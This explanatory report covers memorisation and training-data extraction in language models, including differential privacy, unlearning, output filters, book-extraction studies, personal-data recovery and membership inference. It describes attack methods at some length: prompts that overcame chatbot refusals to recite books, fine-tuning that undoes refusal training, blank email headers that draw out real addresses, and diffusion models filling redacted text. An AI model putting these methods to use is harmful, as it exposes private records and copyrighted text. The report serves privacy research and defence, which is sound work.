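Removing names doesn't remove everything that identifies a person. Wei and colleagues trained models on chats between people with made-up personalities, without ever stating in the chats who had which personality. When the chats appeared 64 times in training, their best attack matched a personality description to the right username out of ten 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Scrubbing is still sensible for fine-tuning data, which a company can inspect, but it doesn't guarantee that people can't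 be identified.

### Differential privacy and VaultGemma

Differential privacy does give a guarantee, and it holds for every record without anyone having to find the sensitive ones. Let *M* be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

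Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

This means that adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an outcome with a 1% chance without the record has at most about a 7.4% chance with it. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Google used this method for the whole pretraining of VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it released in 2025. At each step, the training program computed an adjustment to the weights from each sequence of 1,024 tokens and shrank any adjustment above a fixed size. It then summed the adjustments and added random noise. The noise in any one direction was comparable to the largest contribution a single sequence could make, but small compared with the sum over roughly 518,000 sequences. The model could therefore still learn patterns common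 to many texts, while the effect of any one sequence was hard to detect.

VaultGemma's differential-privacy guarantee has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. Google tested about a million training samples by giving the model 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no exact or near copies, while every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount.

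The protection greatly reduced accuracy. The table shows percentage scores on a science quiz, a test of choosing sensible endings, and a trivia quiz.

| Model | ARC-Easy (science) | HellaSwag (endings) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, no differential privacy | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, from 2019 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

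Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so differential privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. The gap is largest on trivia, as expected from Feldman's argument, because many trivia answers appear in only a few documents.

The guarantee also protects only one sequence, not all of a person's data, and it counts repeated sequences separately. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the general bound rises to ε = 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, which rules out very little. Differential privacy therefore needs deduplication as well. OWASP is right that the method works, but a company following this advice has to decide what counts as one record. For the insurer, that should be everything one customer ever sent, not one email.

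Developers can apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which takes less compute than also applying it during pretraining. This would protect the insurer's emails but not the pretraining text. Google warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

### Removing or hiding what a model has learned

In NIST's taxonomy, unlearning covers methods that cancel a record's influence without full retraining. There is some evidence that engineers can locate memorised text within a model. Eichin and colleagues identified a small set of influential weights, mostly in the model's lower layers, and changing them stopped the final model from reproducing memorised passages. But they knew which passages to target, whereas a company responding to a customer's deletion request may not know how many versions of the customer's details are in the training data. Xu and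 colleagues cite research in which attackers got around unlearning, and recommend using it only in addition to prevention during training.

Output filters block replies that match protected text, without changing the model's weights. MITRE ATLAS lists them as a mitigation, under guardrails. They are useful against accidental copying, but a filter that looks for matching words misses the same content in different words. Meeus and colleagues tested for this in computer code by asking models to complete functions from their training data, then running the completed functions to see whether they behaved like the originals. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, the model reproduced the logic in different code, while a similar model that had not trained on that data failed to reproduce it. Text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions that this test caught.

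Training a chatbot to refuse or to stay on topic can hide memorised text in a similar way. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT produced pieces of newspaper articles from its earlier training after researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service. Anyone who can fine-tune a model may be able to undo this kind of protection, and people who download the weights can run the model without the filter.

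## How extraction is measured, and how much comes out of commercial models

To measure extraction, researchers usually take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the next 50 (about 38 English words) exactly. Carlini and colleagues ran this test on GPT-Neo, Google ran it on VaultGemma, and other developers report results from it when they release a model. Refusals and filters can hide memorised text, so a model may have memorised far more than anyone has extracted.

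The standard extraction test uses greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. It takes little compute because each passage needs only one attempt. But working assistants usually pick tokens partly at random, so the test can miss text that a user would sometimes see. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave 50 tokens of *The Great Gatsby* to Llama 1 13B, an early model from Meta. Greedy decoding produced a slightly altered version of the text that follows, which counts as a failed extraction. When the software instead chooses at random among the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model produces the exact text with a probability of 0.1431, or about one time in seven.

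### Probabilities and repeated attempts

The probability of a particular continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*q* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the model gives the correct token at position *t*, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Anyone with the weights can compute *q* by running the model over the text once, without generating anything. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the text it generates, so they have to estimate *q* by sampling many answers and counting the matches.

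If someone sends the same prompt *n* times, the chance of getting at least one exact copy is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is the chance on a single try. This formula overestimated the success of repeated prompt injections, but it is more accurate for extraction because the prompt and the weights are the same every time.

If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.98, *q* is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, and the probability that at least one of six samples contains an exact copy is 0.93. If each token has a probability of 0.30, *q* is about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. The table shows how quickly extraction becomes harder between these two cases.

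| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 (*q*) | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | about 580 |
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | about 210,000 |
| 0.30 | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ | about 4 × 10²⁶ |

At a thousand attempts per second, extracting the sequence in the last row would take about a million times the age of the universe. Length matters as much as the probability of each token. Ten tokens at 0.80 each have a *q* of about 0.11, so a short secret can be easy to extract even when a long passage with the same probability per token would almost never appear.

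### Near copies

Counting only exact matches misses copies that differ by a comma. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact text had a probability of 0.1431, while two slight variants had probabilities of 0.1477 (the greedy continuation) and 0.0671. The chance of getting an exact or near-exact copy was therefore at least 36%, two and a half times the chance of an exact one.

The total probability of all near copies is hard to calculate because there are so many of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage. Estimating a small total by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead use a search that keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the near copies it finds. This gives a lower bound on the true probability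 and takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

One test used Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The share of passages that the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing rose from 1.42% when only exact copies counted to 2.57% when near copies counted too. For some passages, the probability of an exact copy was zero but the probability of a near copy was above 0.85.

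Near copies matter more for some secrets than for others. A page of a novel is still recognisable with two words changed, and a medical letter with two words changed may reveal just as much as the original. But a claim number with one wrong digit is either another person's number or not in use.

### Telling memorised text from predictable text

A model can reproduce a training passage without having memorised it, for example by copying it from the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it. The model repeated both kinds equally often, so repeating the training passages was not evidence that it had memorised them.

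Cooper and colleagues found the same problem in a more serious method, which counts a sentence as memorised if researchers can find a prompt shorter than the sentence that makes the model produce it. The method finds such a prompt for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also used it to get Llama 2 13B to produce something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after that model's training had ended.

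Predictable wording can also cause false positives. Much of an insurer's letter consists of stock phrases, and a good model can complete many of them in a letter it has never seen. To tell whether the model has memorised a letter, researchers need to compare how well it completes that letter with how well it completes similar letters outside its training data.

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher collects *N* control passages that resemble the suspect passage in source, format and length but were not in the training data. Each passage then gets a score, such as its *q*. For a suspect passage *s*, the conformal p-value is

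*p̂*(*s*) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as *s*) / (*N* + 1)

Suppose four of 999 controls score at least as high as the suspect passage. Then *p̂* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the model had never seen the suspect passage either, that passage would be one more draw from the same pool and rank among the top five of 1,000 only 0.5% of the time. The researcher chooses an acceptable false-positive rate beforehand and declares the passage memorised only if *p̂* is at or below that rate.

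With *N* controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*N* + 1), so a strict test needs many controls. They must also be well matched to the suspect passage, because if they are harder to predict for some reason other than memorisation, such as a different style, the test will indicate memorisation where there is none. A passage that fails the test may still be in the weights, because the test limits false positives but not missed cases.

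Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training data ended in December 2023 and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and used greedy decoding. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the 2024 passages, and the second figure is the false-positive rate. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives, though the comparison doesn't show which ones. The true share may be slightly lower, because a 2024 entry can quote older text that was in the training data.

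With 50-token endings, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages. The false-positive rate was 0.04%, which came from a single control that turned out to contain training text. The usual 50-token test therefore guards well against coincidental matches, but studies that count much shorter matches can substantially exaggerate how much a model leaks.

The longer endings also reveal more memorisation after false positives are subtracted. Cooper and colleagues repeated the analysis with exact probabilities instead of greedy decoding, allowing a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. After subtracting that rate, they could attribute 2.64% of the passages to memorisation using 50-token endings, compared with 1.06% using ten-token endings. A ten-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to stand out from predictable text, whereas the threshold for a 50-token ending was below one in 100,000.

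### Memorised text that nobody can reach

Even a very small probability of generating a passage can be evidence of memorisation if the probability for unseen text is smaller still. Cooper and colleagues tested how small it can be, using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and four books from its training data. They paired each book with one that the same author published after the training data ended. For *The Hunger Games*, they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, from the same series. They removed the newer books' quotations of older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and used the highest probability among the remaining 50-token passages as the threshold for memorisation.

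The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, or an average probability of about 0.29 to 0.38 per token. That is as high as the model scored on any passage of a new book by the same author. The passage in the last row of the table above would clear the lowest threshold but not the highest.

By this standard, the model had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. A single comparison book can't guarantee a particular false-positive rate, so the passages just above each threshold are weak evidence. But most of the result doesn't depend on them, because the shares for the first three books were still 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6% when Cooper and colleagues required probabilities 100,000 times higher.

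Hardly anyone could obtain most of this text by asking for it. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that "extractable memorization" should require both a probability above the threshold and near-certain success within a realistic number of attempts. With a budget of 100,000 attempts and a 95% chance of success, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies if copies must be exact, or 18.7% if near copies count.

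A text can therefore be in the weights and still be practically impossible to extract. If the insurer learns that its model has memorised a claim letter, it should ask how many attempts a customer would need to extract it, and whether a limit on queries would prevent that. But the answer applies only to the prompts and sampling method tested, and another prompt might make the same letter much more probable. Someone with a copy of the weights can also do better than random sampling, because the search for near copies can find some improbable passages with about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. The insurer should therefore be slower to dismiss memorised text if it plans to publish its model than if customers can only send questions.

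### What came out of four commercial models

The standard test works poorly on commercial chatbots because their makers have trained them to answer users rather than to continue text. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got around this with an early version of ChatGPT. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a repetitive prompt made the chatbot produce passages unrelated to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues counted a passage as training text only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text in a large collection of the kind developers train on. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters. The person sending the prompt did not need to know the text beforehand, but could not control what came out.

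In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 specific books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. They gave each model a short passage from the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini and Grok complied, but the researchers had to overcome initial refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1.

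They then measured near-verbatim recall, which is the number of matching words divided by the length of the book. To exclude coincidental matches, they counted only near-exact passages with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book. They allowed small gaps within a passage but did not count the words in them. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

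| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

These figures are not a ranking of the models' safety, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mainly reported the run that produced the most text. GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing the book at the end of the first chapter, which limited its score however much of the book it had memorised. The researchers could get further passages from it by starting from the openings of later chapters.

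The famous result, in which Claude produced more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright, is unusual. Most of the experiments recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had picked books they expected to be able to extract. A small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced was about 3,700 words.

The evidence that this text came from memory is strong. GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters and events but in new wording, and it scored zero. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models got past the opening. One novel is a small control, but a model is very unlikely to produce thousands of words of a particular book almost exactly by guessing.

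Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the problem in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its Claude app. In December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages apply to an earlier generation. Larger successors might memorise more, while better filters or cleaner training data might reduce how much text can be extracted. A March 2026 study of fine-tuning also used models from 2024 and 2025.

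### Recall after fine-tuning

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries of passages from novels into the original text. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books that they had kept out of the fine-tuning data. Any long exact copy from these books therefore had to come from the models' earlier training.

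Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of a passage. Afterwards, the longest exact copy from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as on Murakami's, though this comparison used only one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*. Machine-written stories had a much weaker effect. Liu and colleagues think fine-tuning on familiar text revived what the models had memorised, since they had seen Woolf's novels in pretraining but not the machine-written stories.

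They also tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has published from both before and after chat training. Their measure of copying reached 92.0% before chat training, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after it, and rose again to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Chat training seems to have made the model less likely to reproduce the text without removing the text from its weights.

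Liu and colleagues' main claim is that fine-tuned models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. In September 2026, Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, published a detailed reply arguing that this number is invalid. Cooper co-wrote the studies of near copies, matched comparison and commercial models described above, and so is both an expert on the subject and a co-creator of rival methods.

The dispute is mainly about what counts as a copy. Liu and colleagues generated 100 answers for each passage and looked for runs of at least five words that also appeared anywhere in the book. They then calculated what share of the book's words these runs together covered. Cooper objects that five words is far below the usual minimum of about 37, and that 100 answers per passage add up to about 100 times as much text as the book, so many of the matches could be coincidental.

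The summaries may also have revealed some of the wording. They were about half as long as the passages, followed the same order and kept the characters' names. Liu and colleagues discounted any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt, but a model can rearrange words from a summary into a sentence that happens to match the book. In Cooper's made-up example, the prompt mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the book contains those eight words, the measure counts them as memorised.

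Cooper also says that the right control, which the study lacks, would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended. Liu and colleagues offer a partial control by comparing books with answers that the models wrote from summaries of unrelated books. The measure averaged 11.1% in this comparison, against 48.5% in the main experiment with unfamiliar authors. The lower figure gives an idea of how much of the score comes from common phrases. The comparison can't detect wording that leaked from a book's own summaries, because the answers came from summaries of other books.

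To address the leak, Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries that shared more words with the original passage led to longer exact copies, and found almost no relationship. This is good evidence that the summaries do not explain the longest copies, but it is less helpful for the five-word runs that Cooper is most worried about, because the check used only the longest match for each passage.

Cooper complained that the study did not report how long the matches were. A version of the paper with these figures supports much of the criticism. In the experiment with unfamiliar authors, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. On average, very roughly 3% of a book came out in long exact passages, far less than the headline suggests. But the share was much higher for a few very popular books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in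 runs of more than 50 words, and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorised text. The disagreement is about the amount and whether such copies could replace the books. The method is an impractical way to avoid buying a novel. Cooper estimates that generating the answers from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, and points out that the summaries can't be written without the book.

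Extraction matters to the insurer for a different reason, because a company that fine-tunes a model for ordinary work may unintentionally make it reproduce text from pretraining. Liu and colleagues found that a summary of one passage often led the model to reproduce another passage from the same book. For GPT-4o, these other passages accounted for 39.9% of the exact runs longer than 20 words. When the insurer repeats its safety tests after fine-tuning, it should also check whether the model now reproduces pretraining text.

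### From famous books to private records

The books in these experiments are among the easiest texts to extract, because people have copied and quoted them all over the web and repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's number of ratings on the website Goodreads and how much of it their models reproduced.

Even among published books, results vary widely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book when given a short piece of its opening. The same procedure failed on *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel that was also in the training data. The model wrote a plausible story with the right hero but none of the book's text. Lemley formerly represented Meta in a lawsuit brought by that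 novel's author, so this failure favors a former client, although the Harry Potter result does not.

A complaint letter that appeared once on an obscure forum is probably more like *Sandman Slim* than Harry Potter, so the recall figures for famous books don't predict how often models reveal private records. The figures do show that a model's weights can hold long texts almost word for word, and that a chatbot's refusal to recite a text doesn't prove the text is absent. Both findings could matter for private records that appear many times in the training data, such as an email signature or a customer's details in thousands of automatic messages.

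An attacker trying to extract a private record also faces problems that the researchers did not. The researchers had the opening of each book, but an attacker may not know the words that come before a claim number. The researchers could also check each answer against the original. An attacker who samples a thousand claim numbers may have the right one but be unable to recognise it, unless the model produces it repeatedly or the attacker can test the numbers on another system.

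A private record can be very short, which gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake, so extracting a memorised phone number may take far fewer attempts than extracting a page of a novel. The 50-token rule can't show that the model has memorised the number, but a matched comparison can help. A tester who knows the real number could put it and 999 random numbers of the same format into the same sentence. If the model gives the real one the highest probability, the p-value is 0.001. Ten random digits are much harder to guess than ten tokens of ordinary prose, so even a short match can be convincing evidence of memorisation.

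Filters are also harder to build for private records than for published works. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer along with the title of the book it had been about to recite, which suggests that Google compares answers with a collection of known works. The insurer could similarly check answers against a list of its own claim numbers, but a model developer has no list of everyone whose details appear in its training text.

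## Whether personal data can be recovered from training

Email addresses and phone numbers are short and often follow a pattern, so a model can produce a real one without having memorised it. Researchers disagree about how many apparent leaks are good guesses. In January 2026, one group reported that a model could complete about 1% of the email addresses in its training data, and almost none when the prompt gave no hint of the answer. In May, another group reported that a model produced hundreds of real addresses from prompts containing only an empty email header.

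### Addresses a model can guess

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three models trained on mC4, a public collection of web text. They collected email addresses and phone numbers from mC4 text in 32 languages, gave each model the 100 tokens before each address or number, and let it continue with the most probable token at every step. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

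To find out how many of these were guesses, they measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt. For an address or number *s* and a prompt *p*, the overlap is

*c*(*s*, *p*) = (length of the longest string of characters found in both *s* and *p*) / (length of *s*)

The overlap calculation ignores capitals and punctuation. For an email address, it measures overlap separately for the part before the @ and for the domain without its ending (such as ".com"), then averages the two results, weighted by length.

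Suppose a web page says "For help with your claim, write to Marta Lindqvist at" and then gives the invented address marta.lindqvist@hailbrook.example. The part before the @ has 14 letters, and the prompt contains all 14 in a row, so its overlap is 1. The domain, "hailbrook", has nine letters. The longest piece of it in the prompt is the "ai" in "claim", so its overlap is 2/9. The overlap for the whole address is

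(14 × 1 + 9 × 2/9) / (14 + 9) = 16/23 ≈ 0.70

If the address were ml4471@hailbrook.example, the overlap would be only 0.2, and a model that completed it correctly would almost certainly have been trained on it.

The email addresses that the largest model completed had an average overlap of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it missed. The success rate was close to zero for addresses with an overlap below 0.5. Nearly all the completed phone numbers also had a high overlap, often because a fax number or extension that differed by a digit or two appeared just before them on the page.

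This filter can exclude too much, because many addresses contain their owner's name and a model may have memorised some of those. Stronger evidence comes from a test on 16,826 examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At any level of overlap, the model completed unseen addresses about as often as seen ones. If the model had relied much on memorisation, it should have done better on the addresses it had seen.

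When Luo and colleagues gave the model only a person's name, or a name and one other contact detail, it produced the right email address 0.06% of the time. About 80% of the correct addresses were from Gmail, and most of those were close copies of the name. A correct guess still reveals a real address, but anyone who knows the name could make the same guess.

### Real addresses from an empty header

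Makhlouf and colleagues studied GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021. Its training data included Enron emails, which regulators made public after the American energy company collapsed in 2001. The researchers sent the model 5,000 prompts, each an email header with the sender, recipient and subject left blank, and let it write up to 256 tokens. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct email addresses from the Enron training data.

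They checked every address against the Enron data. Counting every string that looked like an email address would have greatly exaggerated the leak. GPT-J-6B wrote 4,963 distinct strings of this kind, but only 7.5% were real Enron addresses. With a different set of prompts, the smaller GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote 1,632, of which 27 were real.

A blank header contains no name, so by Luo and colleagues' measure it gives the model almost no hint. But the model can write an employee's name in the sender line and then use that name as a hint to build the address. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that some of the addresses may come from the common pattern first.last@enron.com. Testing whether the model also produces Enron addresses that were missing from the training data would help show how many do.

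They also counted how often each address and number appeared in the training data. The table combines 315,000 replies from seven models and three kinds of prompt.

| Appearances in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14 to just under 50 | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| About 50 or more | 26.9% | 26.3% |

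For email addresses, this pattern doesn't prove memorisation, because a model is more likely to write the name of someone who appears often and can then guess the address from the name. The phone numbers are better evidence, because their recovery rate rises just as steeply and a phone number can't be guessed from a name. An address or number in an email signature can easily reach 50 appearances, since every message and quoted reply repeats it.

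### Why the results differ

The headline figures are closer than they look because they measure different things. Luo and colleagues' 1.08% is the share of known addresses that a model could complete, while Makhlouf and colleagues' 374 is the number of addresses they obtained in an average run, about 0.4% of the 86,689 in the Enron training data. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J-6B with the Enron emails, and it completed 0.95% of the addresses. The two groups therefore roughly agree on how much comes out of this model, but they disagree about what it means, since Luo and colleagues again found a higher overlap for the addresses the model completed (0.77) than for those it missed (0.55).

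The form of the prompt also matters. Luo and colleagues asked their largest model 640,000 times, in 32 languages, to list some personal email addresses, and counted 140 real ones. Makhlouf and colleagues got more than twice as many from 5,000 blank email headers. The comparison is rough because the models and training data were different, but a blank header looks like the start of an Enron email, while few web pages start with a request to list addresses. Luo and colleagues also asked for phone numbers and counted 2,074 real ones. They call the leakage negligible, which is reasonable for a success rate of about 0.3%, but it probably still matters to the people whose numbers were leaked.

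Some studies report much higher rates. Maricato (2026, *Leak It*) took 500 documents from the training data of Pythia-6.9B, each containing an email address or phone number, and gave the model the text just before the address or number. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model reproduced the exact address or number within 32 random attempts and did not produce it when given an unrelated prompt. The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers.

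The unrelated prompt rules out addresses that the model writes everywhere, such as a popular website's support address. But it also removes the owner's name, so an address that the model guessed from the name still counts as a leak. Luo and colleagues' test on unseen addresses shows that a model can reproduce an address it has never seen if the prompt contains enough of the answer, contrary to Maricato's argument that this can't happen by chance. The 21.3% therefore probably includes many guesses. The figure for phone numbers is harder to attribute to guessing, although some prompts may have contained a similar number.

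The rate was also higher for computer code and configuration files (35.8%) than for ordinary prose (12.1%). Code is the most heavily duplicated material in this training data, so repetition may explain much of the difference. Yet when Maricato compared a smaller Pythia model with a version trained on deduplicated text, the rates were about the same (12.8% and 14.0%). The deduplicated collection was smaller, and the model trained on it made about one and a half passes through the text, which may have cancelled out the benefit of removing duplicates.

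*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, October 2026) used longer prompts, with 200 tokens of the original English web page. GPT-J-6B completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses (15.5%) and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers (16.5%). These figures include every exact match, whether or not the prompt contained the owner's name, so they also mix memorized data with correct guesses.

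They then translated the prompts, which gives some idea of how much the model had memorised and how much it was guessing. A translation keeps people's names, so a model that was only guessing from names should still do fairly well. When the prompts were in French, GPT-J-6B wrote an email address in 2,811 cases, but only 121 were correct. This suggests that many of its successes depended on the original English wording, as one would expect from memorised text. But the model was trained mainly on English, so it may also be worse at using clues in French. Rewording the prompts in English cut successful completions of email addresses and Twitter handles to between a quarter and a third.

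Translating the prompts made less difference to models trained on several languages. Qwen2.5 7B completed 328 email addresses from the English prompts and between 193 and 227 from the translations. Nazare and colleagues conclude that a model can memorise a detail in one language and reveal it in another. If so, the insurer should test its assistant in every language its customers use. The evidence is weaker for Qwen than for GPT-J, though, because nobody outside the company that made Qwen knows whether it was trained on these pages. It may instead be better at guessing addresses from a French prompt.

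How often data was repeated in training explains more of the disagreement than the type of model does. Makhlouf and colleagues found no consistent difference between models of similar size from different families, but size did matter. With blank headers, the number of real addresses per run rose from 6 for a Pythia model with 160 million weights to 263 for one with 1.4 billion. These models might output a phone number from a widely copied email signature, but probably none would output one that appeared only once on an obscure web page.

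None of these studies tested a current commercial model. The models they used date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 13 billion weights. Maricato leaves commercial models to future work. The closest test is the 2023 attack on ChatGPT by Nasr and colleagues, described in the previous section, which revealed some personal details along with other training text. Companies don't publish their training data, so an outsider can't easily tell a memorised address from a lucky guess, or choose addresses the model has certainly never seen. Commercial models also differ in size, training data and filters, so the rates for small open models can't be assumed to apply to them.

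### Fine-tuning on private records

The evidence is much less reassuring when a company trains a model on its own records. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two small models on 14,500 ordinary Enron emails and 2,000 others that contained phone numbers. They trained small adapters, as many companies do, and repeated some of the emails that had phone numbers. They then gave each model the text that came before a number. The table shows how often each model produced the correct number on a single attempt, by the number of copies of the email in the fine-tuning data.

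| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Some of these numbers may have been easy to guess, for example because an email contained the same number twice. But guessing doesn't easily explain the steep rise with repetition. The rates for numbers included only once are also far above the 0.23% that Luo and colleagues found for pretraining, even though they tested a model about ten times larger.

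*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) compares how much personal data a model recovers from emails it was trained on and from emails it was not. A diffusion language model starts with a text in which some or all of the tokens are blank and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the words on both sides. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a model of this kind, on 10,000 Enron emails, going through them five times. They then gave it the first and last 25 tokens of a 100-token passage and had it fill in the middle. It recovered 6.33% of the email addresses in emails it had trained on and 0.11% of those in emails it had not. For phone numbers, the figures were 4.56% and 0.05%.

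This gap is very different from Luo and colleagues' result, in which seen and unseen addresses came out about equally often. Repeated training on a small collection of emails is a more likely reason for the difference than the type of model. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned both LLaDA and LLaMA-2-7B, an ordinary model that writes from left to right, and each went over the emails five times. Given the text before each address, LLaMA-2-7B completed 35.9% of the addresses and LLaDA completed 16.3%.

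A diffusion model also creates a risk for companies that publish redacted documents. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes one on customer emails and later has to release the emails in a court case, with addresses and phone numbers blacked out. Someone with access to the model could ask it to fill in the gaps. In a similar test by Wang and Asokan, LLaDA recovered 40.5% of the email addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers, up from 1.4% and 0.3% before fine-tuning.

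Later training did not reliably remove the records. When Wang and Asokan trained the fine-tuned LLaDA further on general instructions and answers, the model recovered fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers as before.

These experiments make the attack easier than it would usually be, because most of the insurer's customers would not know the exact words that came before somebody else's phone number. A former employee or anyone who received the original email might know them. However, companies often fine-tune much larger models, which are likely to memorise more. Even after scrubbing its emails, the insurer should test whether the model can complete any details that the software missed.

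### Membership inference

In membership inference, unlike extraction, the attacker already has the record and only wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer can itself be sensitive. If the insurer trained a model only on suspected fraud cases, an attacker who confirmed that a customer's emails were in the training data would learn that the insurer had suspected that customer.

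The simplest method treats an unusually low loss on the record as a sign of membership, but a dull, predictable letter also has a low loss. Stronger attacks correct for this by training other models, some with the record and some without it, and calculating the ratio

Λ = Pr(observed loss | trained with the record) / Pr(observed loss | trained without it)

A ratio well above 1 points to membership. This is expensive, because the attacker has to train many models similar to the target.

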